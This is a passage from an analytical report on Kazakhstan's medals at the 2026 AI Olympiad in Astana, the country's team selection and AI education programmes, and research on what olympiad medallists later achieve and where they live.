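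## How Kazakhstan's team did in Astana

Kazakhstan's eight students won two gold, two silver and four bronze medals. DKNews.kz places the country sixth in an unofficial medal table. Dauzhan Beketov came second in the Individual Contest. He is the first Kazakh student to finish in the overall top three, although IOAI has ranked students individually only since 2025.

| Student | Beijing 2025 | Astana 2026 |
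|---|---|---|
| Dauzhan Beketov | Bronze | Gold (second overall) |
| Sultanbi Isatai | Gold | Gold |
| Abu Kanabek | Gold | Silver |
| Alem Amenov | Not on the team | Silver |
| Zhanibek Kassymkhan | Gold | Bronze |
| Islamnur Khusainov | Not on the team | Bronze |
| Ulugbek Usmanov | Not on the team | Bronze |
| Dinmukhammed Yntykbay | Not on the team | Bronze |

### Ranks without scores

IOAI does not appear to have published scores or medal thresholds for 2026, so it is unclear how close the four bronze medallists came to missing a medal. The medal counts give a range of ranks for each student. AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int'l AI Olympiad debut* (2026), a press release about the Philippine team, reports 37 gold, 73 silver and 110 bronze medals. If nobody tied at a threshold, gold medallists finished 1st to 37th, silver medallists 38th to 110th and bronze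 medallists 111th to 220th. The best Filipino student came 80th and won silver, which is consistent with these ranges.

Under IOAI's medal fractions, those totals also imply that 439 or 440 students competed for medals. JetBrains' count of 440 participants therefore probably leaves out the GAITE teams, and the press release's figure of 466 competitors probably includes them.

Beketov placed second, and Isatai placed somewhere between 4th and 37th. Given the possible ranks of the other six members, the average rank of all eight was between 67th and 142nd. Eight students drawn at random would average about 220th.

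### The leading countries

Russia won seven golds and a bronze, according to RT en Español's *Escolares rusos triunfan en una olimpiada internacional de IA con 8 medallas* (2026). China won five golds, its first at the IOAI, and three silvers, according to the *Yangtse Evening Post* (2026). Poland came third with four golds and four silvers, according to Starużyk's *Polscy uczniowie wykosili konkurencję* (2026). Students from these three countries made up about 5% of those who competed for medals and won 16 of the 37 golds.

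| Country | Beijing 2025: gold, silver, bronze | Astana 2026: gold, silver, bronze |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6, 1, 1 | 7, 0, 1 |
| China | 0, 4, 3 | 5, 3, 0 |
| Poland | 3, 3, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |
| Kazakhstan | 3, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 4 |

Kazakhstan was clearly behind Russia and China. Even if every Russian except the overall winner finished at the bottom of their medal class, Russia's average rank would be about 54th, better than Kazakhstan's best possible average. China's worst possible average was 59th. Poland's was 72nd, so Poland was almost certainly ahead too.

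As in 2025, Kazakhstan's place depends on how countries are ranked. It tied for first by total medals, with eight, the most a country can win. Every student on some smaller teams also won a medal. Iran's four students won one gold, two silvers and a bronze, according to PressTV's *Iran wins four medals at 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Philippines won a silver and three bronzes in its first year.

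### The Team Challenge

The ten finalists in the Team Challenge presented their solutions to an international jury, according to Astana Hub. New Zealand, Hong Kong and Brazil won the special awards.

Safin lists no first, second or third place, so the closest thing to an overall winner is New Zealand, which received the award for best performance in the robot contest. According to Starużyk's headline, Poland took third place "in the group contest", which probably refers to the table of countries.

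Neither Kazakhstan nor the three countries with the most gold medals won any of the awards. This is not very surprising, because the challenge depends on controlling robots and dividing up work, and the Individual Contest hardly tests either.

### About as good as Beijing

Kazakhstan won one more medal than in 2025 but one fewer gold. IOAI awards each colour of medal to a fixed share of the field, so results from the two years are roughly comparable. Four Kazakh students finished in the top quarter each year. The team scored 14 points in both Beijing and Astana, counting three for a gold, two for a silver and one for a bronze.

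DKNews.kz calls the Astana result "historic", which is fair for Beketov's second place. The team as a whole did about as well as the year before. Its rank still fell to sixth, from joint fourth in the 2025 table, which broke ties by silver and bronze medals. China's improvement accounts for one of the two places lost.

### Four students at two olympiads

Four students competed in both 2025 and 2026. Isatai won gold both times. Kanabek went from gold to silver, Kassymkhan from gold to bronze, and Beketov from bronze to gold. The 2025 results come from Astana Hub, which lists the medals by name.

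Some of these changes may be smaller than they look. The last gold medallist in Beijing was 24th of 284, and the first silver medallist in Astana was 38th of about 440. Both ranked about 8.5% of the way down the field, so Kanabek could have won a different medal with almost the same relative rank. Kassymkhan must have fallen further, from the top 8.5% to outside the top quarter.

The problems also changed. At least four of the six in Beijing seem to have been about images, compared with two of the six this time. A student who was especially good at computer vision would have had fewer chances to use that skill in Astana.

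The number of medals grows with the number of contestants, so a larger field does not make gold rarer. Who the extra contestants are matters more. China's students won no golds in Beijing and five in Astana, which left fewer for everyone else.

Luck could explain much of the rest. Suppose students' totals in both years follow a bell curve, and the two fields are equally strong. The correlation between the two years measures how far students keep their order: at 1 they keep it exactly, and at 0 the results are unrelated. A student who won gold the first time would then have these chances the second time:

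| Correlation between years | Gold | Silver | Bronze | No medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% | 28% | 26% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 34% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 30% | 3% | Under 1% |

Kazakhstan's three returning gold medallists won one gold, one silver and one bronze. The chance of that combination is about 11% with a correlation of 0.4, 15% with 0.7 and 4% with 0.9. The result is therefore nearly as likely if luck matters a great deal as if it matters much less. Three students are too few to show which is true, and adding Beketov hardly helps. Estimating the correlation properly would require the results of every student, from all countries, who competed in both years.

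Luck is a poor explanation for Beketov's rise, however. Bronze medallists in Beijing finished between 72nd and 142nd. Even if the 2026 ranking had been random, a given student would have had less than a 0.5% chance of finishing in the top two. Beketov most likely improved a lot in a year, which is common at that age. Still, it is easy to read too much into one case, because people pick out the most striking change among hundreds of students after the fact.

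### What eight medals show about the selection

Half of the students competing for medals won one, so the chance that eight students drawn at random would all win medals is about (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. Kazakhstan's team was clearly better than the field's average.

This test is easier for an established country than it looks. At least 45 of the 108 countries in Astana had not been in Beijing, and many of their students were probably new to this kind of contest. From Beijing to Astana, the number of students competing for medals grew by about 156 and the number of medals by 78. If the extra 156 students had won nothing, 77% of the others would have won medals, and the chance that eight students picked at random from those others all won medals would have been about one in eight.

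That is an extreme case, because some new countries did well. AlphaGalileo reports that 11 of 18 first-time countries won at least one silver, though 18 seems too low for all the new countries and may cover only those that won medals. If 30% of the extra students won medals, the share among the others would be 61%. Eight students chosen at random from those others would all win medals about once in 50 times, so Kazakhstan's result would still be hard to explain by luck.

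At least three other countries (Russia, China and Poland) also won eight medals each with eight students. Russia chose its team without a shortlist. Different selection methods can evidently produce this result, so it is weak evidence for Kazakhstan's method.

The team's result also doesn't show that CPFED chose the best eight, because the students it left out never competed. Suppose each of the 12 students on the shortlist had a 90% chance of winning a medal. If CPFED had picked eight of them at random, there would still have been about a 43% chance that all eight won medals. Nearly all the useful selection could have happened at the April final, with the last cut from 12 to eight adding nothing.

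#### What data would settle it

CPFED could check its selection by comparing students' scores in April and at the training camps with their scores in Astana. If the camp scores predicted the olympiad scores better than the April scores did, CPFED would have a good reason to give the camps more weight.

Comparing April and olympiad scores for only the eight who competed would make the selection look worse than it is. Without the weakest candidates, the students are more alike, so small differences and luck affect their order more. For example, if the two scores had a correlation of 0.7 among all 40 finalists, it would be only about 0.4 among the top eight. With so few students, the measured correlation could easily be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.9, so CPFED would need to combine several years of results.

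A more direct check would be for the four remaining students on the shortlist to solve the olympiad problems in the same six hours, before seeing any solutions, and for CPFED to score their work with the same formula. If one of the four regularly beat several team members, the last cut would need changing. One such case in one year would be weak evidence, since an exam can easily rank two similar students in the wrong order.

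It is too late to do this fairly for Astana because the problems are public. CPFED could do it during the Singapore olympiad in July 2027 if IOAI agreed to share the problems as each round began.

### Training and the other explanations

CPFED secretary general Danabek Kaliazhdarov attributed the medals to the dedication of students, coaches and mentors, and to the "entire ecosystem we have been building", according to DKNews.kz. Astana Hub had credited "systematic work by mentors" after Beijing. After EUROAI, Korzhumbayev quoted an official statement that mentioned "systematic efforts to support young talent".

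Training probably helped. All four newcomers won medals after at most four months in the national squad, and it is hard to do well on these problems without practising similar ones. But CPFED is judging its own work, and it has no similar group of untrained students to compare them with. The same students might have learned much of the material on their own.

Kazakhstan was already strong in programming. Its students won one gold and three silvers at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, according to QazMonitor's *Kazakh School Student Ranks Among World’s Top Five Programmers*. Astana TV (2026) reports that 375 students from 92 countries competed. The contest normally uses the same medal fractions as the IOAI, so all four Kazakh medallists were in about the top quarter, compared with four of the eight at the IOAI. This suggests that Kazakhstan has a good supply of strong young programmers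 whom CPFED can teach machine learning.

Programming skill alone is not enough to do well at the IOAI, however. China has long been one of the strongest countries in informatics, but its eight students won no golds at the IOAI in 2025. China won five golds a year later, and better preparation for this specific contest may explain much of the improvement.

The returning students also account for much of Kazakhstan's result. On a scale of three points for a gold, they earned nine of the team's 14 points, and the four newcomers earned the other five. Experience may have helped, but the returning students had already been stronger than most of their teammates in Beijing, where they earned ten points and the other four students earned four. Their total fell slightly in 2026, so there is no sign of a large gain from experience. Without it, though, they might have fallen further against a stronger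 group at the top.

There is little evidence that competing at home mattered much. The team avoided a long flight and a change of time zone, but none of its members attended school in Astana. According to AlphaGalileo, the olympiad was the first event in the new buildings of the Kazakh National University of Sports, so the home students had no chance to get used to competing there. Kazakhstan had done equally well in Beijing in 2025, and China, that year's host, did far better in Astana than it had at home.

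Having many able students and four returning medallists probably explains most of the result. Nobody has measured how much training added. CPFED could get a rough estimate by giving the shortlisted students two equally difficult sets of problems, one before the camps and one after. Some of the improvement would come from the students' own practice, so CPFED should also give both sets to the finalists who just missed the shortlist and see how much less they improve.

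## What a country gains from its olympiad students

Kazakhstan's government wants to make the state fully digital within three years, train AI specialists at home and raise the country's international standing. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev set the three-year target in his 2025 address to the nation and repeated it when he opened the IOAI in Astana, according to the newspaper *Vremya* (2026). He had declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence to speed up the work.

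Kazakhstan already has good online public services, ranking 24th of 193 countries in the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, but the ranking mostly reflects work done before the current AI programmes. The government created a ministry for AI and digital development in 2025, and 365info.kz (2026) lists a Digital Code and laws on AI, digital assets and cybersecurity among recent legislation.

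### Targets and results

The government launched the largest training programme, AI-Sana, in 2024. The target is 650,000 undergraduate, master's and doctoral students, according to The Times of Central Asia. Students first take a basic course, then learn to apply AI and develop a business idea, and the best teams are meant to found companies. Alem.ai, the centre that hosted the robot final, opened in October 2025.

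The government also aims to teach AI skills to one million people in five years, including civil servants and employees of private companies (Birbayeva, 2026, *Hosting Global AI Olympiad, Kazakhstan Looks Beyond Competition*).

The first university for AI, Qazaq AI Research University, opened in Astana in September 2026. Its planned first intake was 400 bachelor's students (308 of them on state grants), 100 master's students and 100 employees of the state investment fund (Pokidaev, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rolls Out AI Education From School to University*). On 18 September 2026, Astana TV published government figures on the progress of some of these programmes.

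| Programme | Target | Result by 18 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Sana, for university students | 650,000 students | More than 703,000 certificates |
| Qazaq AI Research University | 600 students and trainees in 2026–27 | 525 |
| TUMO Astana, free technology courses for ages 12 to 18 | 5,000 by the end of 2026 | 2,376 |

AI-Sana appears to have passed its target for the number of students, but the reported result is a count of certificates, and one student may hold several. A certificate for a basic course also doesn't make anyone a specialist. More than 100,000 students had completed the advanced training, about 15% of the 650,000.

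Students had written more than 22,000 project plans, but only 515 projects, or about 2%, had reached testing or use. Казахстанская правда's *AI-Sana создает экосистему будущего* (2026) (AI-Sana is creating the ecosystem of the future) reported 442 projects two weeks earlier, 188 of them in education. One of these, a system for supervising online exams, had more than 180,000 users. The government wants to turn 1,500 student teams into start-ups, about three times the number of projects then in testing or use.

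Schools have moved more slowly. In May 2026 Tokayev signed a decree to bring AI into them. It required a full plan by 1 July and pilot schools with working internet connections by 1 August. At a teachers' conference in late August, Tokayev said that the decree's implementation "has not been properly ensured" and called this "a major shortcoming", according to The Times of Central Asia's *AI in Education*. The country missed deadlines for its schools even though it organised the olympiad, a contest for several hundred teenagers, in four months. The olympiad had closed less than three weeks before the speech.

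Tokayev also argued that Kazakhstan cannot separate the training of specialists from school education, and he asked the government to look into a Kazakh-Chinese AI school in Astana (Caravan.kz, 2026).

### Who paid for the olympiad

The olympiad's general partner was Kaspi.kz, and the financial group Freedom Holding was a "diamond sponsor". The visiting teams also paid entry fees. Safin does not give the total cost, the sponsors' contributions or the state's share, so it is hard to say how much the public paid.

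The sponsors mostly describe their support as an investment in talent. Earlier in the year, Kaspi.kz released an AI assistant built by a Kazakh team, and it says the country needs programmers, engineers and researchers to make more such products. Its co-founder Mikhail Lomtadze said the country's future depends on the success of talented young people. CPFED's president, Bagdat Mussin, said large companies also need to develop the industry around them.

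A more direct benefit, according to Anuar Aimoldin of IOAI's Scientific Committee, is that the strongest young people in the field notice sponsors. A company that wants to hire these students in five years can introduce itself now for much less than the cost of recruiting an experienced engineer. But it benefits only if some of them later want to work for it, and many of the best will have offers from abroad.

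Astana.kz's *Astana Hosts IOAI 2026* (2026) says that hosting also strengthens the capital's position as an international hub for science, technology and education. The event brought visitors and publicity, but the city has an interest in making this claim. Better evidence would be a rise in foreign applications to the new university, or in research projects with the countries that sent teams.

### Do olympiad scores predict research careers?

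The best evidence comes from mathematics, whose olympiad is old enough for former contestants to have had full careers. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people whose last International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was between 1981 and 2000. They matched the names to databases of doctorates and mathematical publications, then compared contestants from the same country and year.

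Of the IMO contestants, 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning one, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

The differences were largest at the highest level of achievement. Among people with a doctorate in mathematics, former IMO gold medallists were 50 times as likely as graduates of the ten leading departments to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. That ratio is based on few people, however, since only about nine of the contestants (0.2%) won the medal.

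A high score could predict a career without helping to cause it. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule compared students who scored just above and just below the medal thresholds. These students were almost equally good but received different medals. The higher medal did not make them more likely to earn a doctorate. This suggests that high scorers would do well anyway, and that the medal itself changes little.

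This matters for Kazakhstan because its programme both finds students and trains them. The IMO research supports the case for finding them. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) acknowledges that there is much less evidence on whether olympiad training improves later careers.

### Careers in richer and poorer countries

Agarwal and Gaule also compared contestants from richer and poorer countries who had the same IMO score. Those from poorer countries went on to do less mathematics.

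| Country's income group in 2000 | Doctorates in mathematics, compared with rich countries | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-middle | 4 percentage points lower | 8% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Lower-middle | 10 points lower | 19% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Low | 15 points lower | 34% fewer | 56% fewer |

The last two columns show differences in logarithms as percentages, which exaggerates the larger gaps. Converted exactly, the low-income gaps are about 29% and 43%, which is still a lot of lost work from people who had done equally well as teenagers.

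Kazakhstan was a lower-middle-income country in 2000 and has since moved into the upper-middle-income group, where the gaps were much smaller. Medallists from upper-middle-income countries were also eight percentage points more likely than those from rich countries to work in academic fields outside mathematics, so some of the talent that mathematics lost went into other research.

The gaps have several possible causes. Universities in poorer countries tend to be worse, and a student with little money may choose a well-paid job over years of study. Some students may have entered the olympiad mainly to get into a good university. Others may have trained so hard that their score overstated their ability. The data can't separate these explanations, but a government can address the first two with better universities and grants.

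### Who leaves

A talented student who moves abroad may contribute more to science but less to the country that trained them. In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) looked up where about 2,200 IMO medallists lived in 2016 and counted their publications, weighted by citations. They compared medallists from the same country and year who had the same score.

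Their estimates imply that people who moved to the United States produced about five times as much as those who stayed home, and that people who moved to other countries produced about three times as much as those who stayed.

Part of this difference probably comes from who chooses to move, since the most ambitious mathematicians may be the most willing to emigrate, even among students with equal scores. The researchers also found a current job and address for only 55% of the medallists and assumed that the rest had stayed at home. People who publish nothing are harder to find online, so this assumption may have lowered the average for the group counted as staying.

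The same researchers surveyed 610 more recent IMO contestants from 76 countries. Among those from developing countries, 66% would have liked to study in the United States, but only 25% did. Another 24% went to other foreign countries, and 51% studied at home, although only 11% had wanted to.

Money was a large part of the reason. When students had to choose between an unfunded place at a higher-ranked university and a funded place at a lower-ranked one, those from developing countries were 27 percentage points more likely to take the funded place. In *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) estimated that removing the barriers could raise the scientific output of future contestants by up to 50%. This assumes that moving causes the whole difference in output, so the true gain is probably smaller.

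Based on these results, paying for Kazakhstan's best students to go abroad would probably help their research, but some would not come back. Funding them well at home would keep more of them in the country, but their research might suffer. One compromise is to require graduates to return, as Bolashak, Kazakhstan's state scholarship for study abroad, already does.

Birbayeva cites experts who think long-term success depends less on attracting talent than on giving people reasons to stay, such as research that leads to products. A scholarship contract can bring a graduate home for a few years, but a good laboratory or company gives them a reason to stay longer.

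### From mathematics to AI

Nobody can yet repeat these studies for the IOAI, because hardly any of its contestants have had time to finish a degree.

The informatics olympiad is probably the closest older contest to the AI olympiad. *Finding Young Einsteins* tracked the top 100 scorers at each of five science olympiads in 2000. Of the informatics students, 46% earned a doctorate, compared with 65% in mathematics. It also looked at 126 major scientific prizes awarded from 2010 to 2023 and compared olympiad medallists with graduates of ten leading universities.

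| Medal | Chance of a major scientific prize, compared with those graduates |
|---|---|
| IMO gold | 70 times |
| IMO silver | 24 times |
| Informatics gold | 17 times |
| Informatics silver | 4 times |

Informatics medals therefore predict scientific success too, but less strongly. Medals in biology and chemistry hardly predicted prizes, so a finding about one olympiad may not hold for another.

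Doctorates and prizes may also be the wrong measures for AI, because much of the work takes place in companies. Three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had taken part in science olympiads. Their careers show that olympiad contestants can go on to do important work in AI, but not how often they do. A proper study would follow all the contestants, including those who now have ordinary programming jobs, and record what they built as well as what they published.

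The gap between richer and poorer countries could be wider in AI than in mathematics. A mathematician in a poor country can do good work with paper, books and an internet connection, but an AI researcher often needs expensive computing and may be unable to test an idea without it. If the gap is wider, Kazakhstan's new supercomputers could help its former medallists more than another training camp would.

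Kazakhstan sent 12 different students to the IOAI in 2025 and 2026, four of them twice. If it continues to send eight a year, half of them new, it will have had 44 team members after ten years. Even if all 44 stay and do well, they can't fill the jobs the government has in mind when it talks of a million people with AI skills. They could still matter a good deal if a few of them start companies, lead laboratories or teach.

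### What the medallists receive

CPFED and its partners gave the 2026 team cash prizes, with support from Kaspi.kz and Freedom Holding. Safin reports 6.5 million tenge (about $14,000 at the August exchange rate) for a gold medal, 4.3 million ($9,200) for a silver and 2.2 million ($4,700) for a bronze. The eight students' prizes therefore came to 30.4 million tenge, about $65,000. Each mentor was to receive two million tenge.

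This is a lot of money for a teenager. It could pay for a powerful computer or a year's living costs, but even a gold medallist's prize covers only a small part of a degree at an expensive American university, so the prizes are unlikely to decide where most medallists study.

University grants could have more influence. At the new AI university, state grants cover 77% of the planned bachelor's places. Its three-year course aims to train engineers who can build AI systems instead of only using existing ones. That might suit a medallist who wants to stay in Kazakhstan, although the university is in its first year and has no graduates and little reputation yet.

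The government's plans depend more on how many of Kazakhstan's medallists leave, and how many return, than on the number of medals. The 2021 migration study has no separate figure for Kazakhstan. Researchers could work one out by tracing the country's older medallists in mathematics and informatics, whose names the olympiads publish. They could record where each medallist studied and where they lived 10 and 20 years later.

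A study of how many medallists live abroad should also count how many students who narrowly missed the national team do. If 60% of medallists and 55% of those students live abroad, most of the medallists would probably have left anyway. The 60% figure alone could make it seem that olympiads drive people away.

### A few students or many

Scientific achievement is unequal, so there is a case for spending on a few gifted students. *Finding Young Einsteins* reports that 5% of major prize winners were former olympiad contestants, although only a few hundred students a year competed when most of those winners were young. Supporting such students is also cheap. If the sponsors had divided the team's prize money among the 650,000 students AI-Sana aims to reach, each would have received about 47 tenge, or ten US cents.

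Supporters of broad teaching can reply that Kazakhstan needs other skills from most of its AI workforce. A hospital that wants to use AI on its scans needs doctors who can spot a wrong result and technicians who can keep the system running, rather than a Fields medallist. Mussin made a similar point during the olympiad, saying that deep knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology remains as important as programming.

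Olympiad students are the people most able to emigrate. If half of a team leaves, the country loses half of what it spent on them. Someone who learns to use AI in a local job will usually stay. Emigrants can help from abroad by hiring Kazakh graduates or investing in Kazakhstan, but the IMO studies did not measure this.

The weak point of broad teaching is its quality, because issuing 700,000 certificates is much easier than checking what their holders can do. AI tools also change so quickly that a short course on one of them may soon be out of date. There is also a risk to young children's basic skills. *Tokayev Criticizes Delays in Kazakhstan's School AI Rollout* (Pokidaev, 2026) notes that Norway has restricted generative AI for younger pupils because of this concern.

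A reasonable answer is to teach more of the skills that stay useful, such as statistics, programming and how to test whether a model works. That takes longer than a basic course and needs better teachers. More than 350,000 Kazakh teachers have had some training in using AI, but preparing a lesson with a chatbot is quite different from teaching a class why a model fails on new data.

Some programmes fall between the two extremes. In November 2026, ML School Kazakhstan accepted 32 of more than 800 applicants for two years of training in machine learning, according to Astana TV's *ML School Kazakhstan начала подготовку первых 32 специалистов по AI* (ML School Kazakhstan has begun training its first 32 AI specialists, 2026). The school, run by Yandex Qazaqstan, Astana Hub and Alem.ai, selects almost as strictly as an olympiad but aims to produce specialists for science and industry. Its 32 students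 are still far too few to supply an industry, so the school's value depends on whether others can copy it.

#### A wider search also helps the team

A country that wants a strong team also has reason to reach many students, because it can pick its best only from those who enter. If ability follows a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of ten, the best eight of 500 randomly chosen students will average about 75 points, and the best eight of 5,000 about 82.

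The real gain would be smaller, since the students who already apply to AI Olymp are probably stronger than average. But some able students will never have heard of it or had anyone to teach them programming. Adding them to the applicants would improve the team even if the training stayed the same.

Brazil's mathematics olympiad for public schools reaches about 18 million students. Kazakhstan has roughly a tenth of Brazil's population, so a contest that reached the same share of the population would have well over a million entrants. AI Olymp has about 500. Students need only a pen to sit a mathematics paper, so a mathematics contest can grow to that scale much more easily than an AI contest. An AI contest could start with a short written test of logic and data, then provide computers for the students who do well.

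A large contest can also help students who win nothing. *Finding Young Einsteins* cites a study of the Brazilian olympiad in which an honourable mention raised the confidence of the winner and the winner's schoolmates. If AI Olymp has a similar effect, a school's first finalist may do more good than a fourth finalist from a school that sends them every year.

### Who gets the chance

Access is unequal between countries. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the IMO contestants Agarwal and Gaule followed, and 64% of the gold medallists. Similar gaps can exist within a country.

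In Kazakhstan, a student's chance of making the olympiad team probably depends more on the type of school than on the region. The 2026 team came from five cities, but no member attended a rural school, and nearly all went to selective ones. Kazakhstan has more than 2,600 small rural schools, where one teacher may have to cover several subjects and a good computer science teacher is hard to find.

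The government is testing AI tools in these schools partly to narrow the gap. According to Pokidaev, the trial was due to begin in ten schools in the Pavlodar and Kyzylorda regions on 1 September 2026, grow to 50 schools in November and add another 300 in January 2027. The full trial should cover 500 schools, about a fifth of the total.

The trial's first pupils are in grade 4, and AI Olymp starts at grade 9, so none of them can enter before the 2031–32 school year. Older rural students need something sooner, such as online coaching or a separate division like the one CPFED already has in another contest. Tomorrow School, a free programming school with branches in 14 regions, takes only adults. TUMO accepts teenagers, but its centre is in Astana.

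Language can be a barrier too. The rural trial uses Kazakh and Russian, but the AI university teaches its bachelor's course entirely in English, and most documentation for machine-learning software is in English. A student from a Kazakh-speaking village may therefore have to learn AI and English at the same time. Translated problems help during a contest, but not during the years of study before it. Al-Farabi Kazakh National University planned to finish a large language model for Kazakh in 2026, which could make it easier to study AI without fluent English.

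Girls are rare at this level in many countries. About 10% of the contestants at the 2018 International Mathematical Olympiad were female. Judging by their names, all eight members of Kazakhstan's 2026 team were boys. A team of eight would be all male about 43% of the time if girls made up a tenth of equally strong candidates, and about 0.4% of the time if they made up half.

The imbalance therefore probably began well before CPFED chose the final eight. Counting the girls among the applicants, the 40 finalists and the 12 shortlisted students would show where most of it arose. If few girls apply, schools and clubs need to encourage more girls to start, and a girls' contest like the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad might help. If many apply but few reach the final, CPFED should look at the online round.
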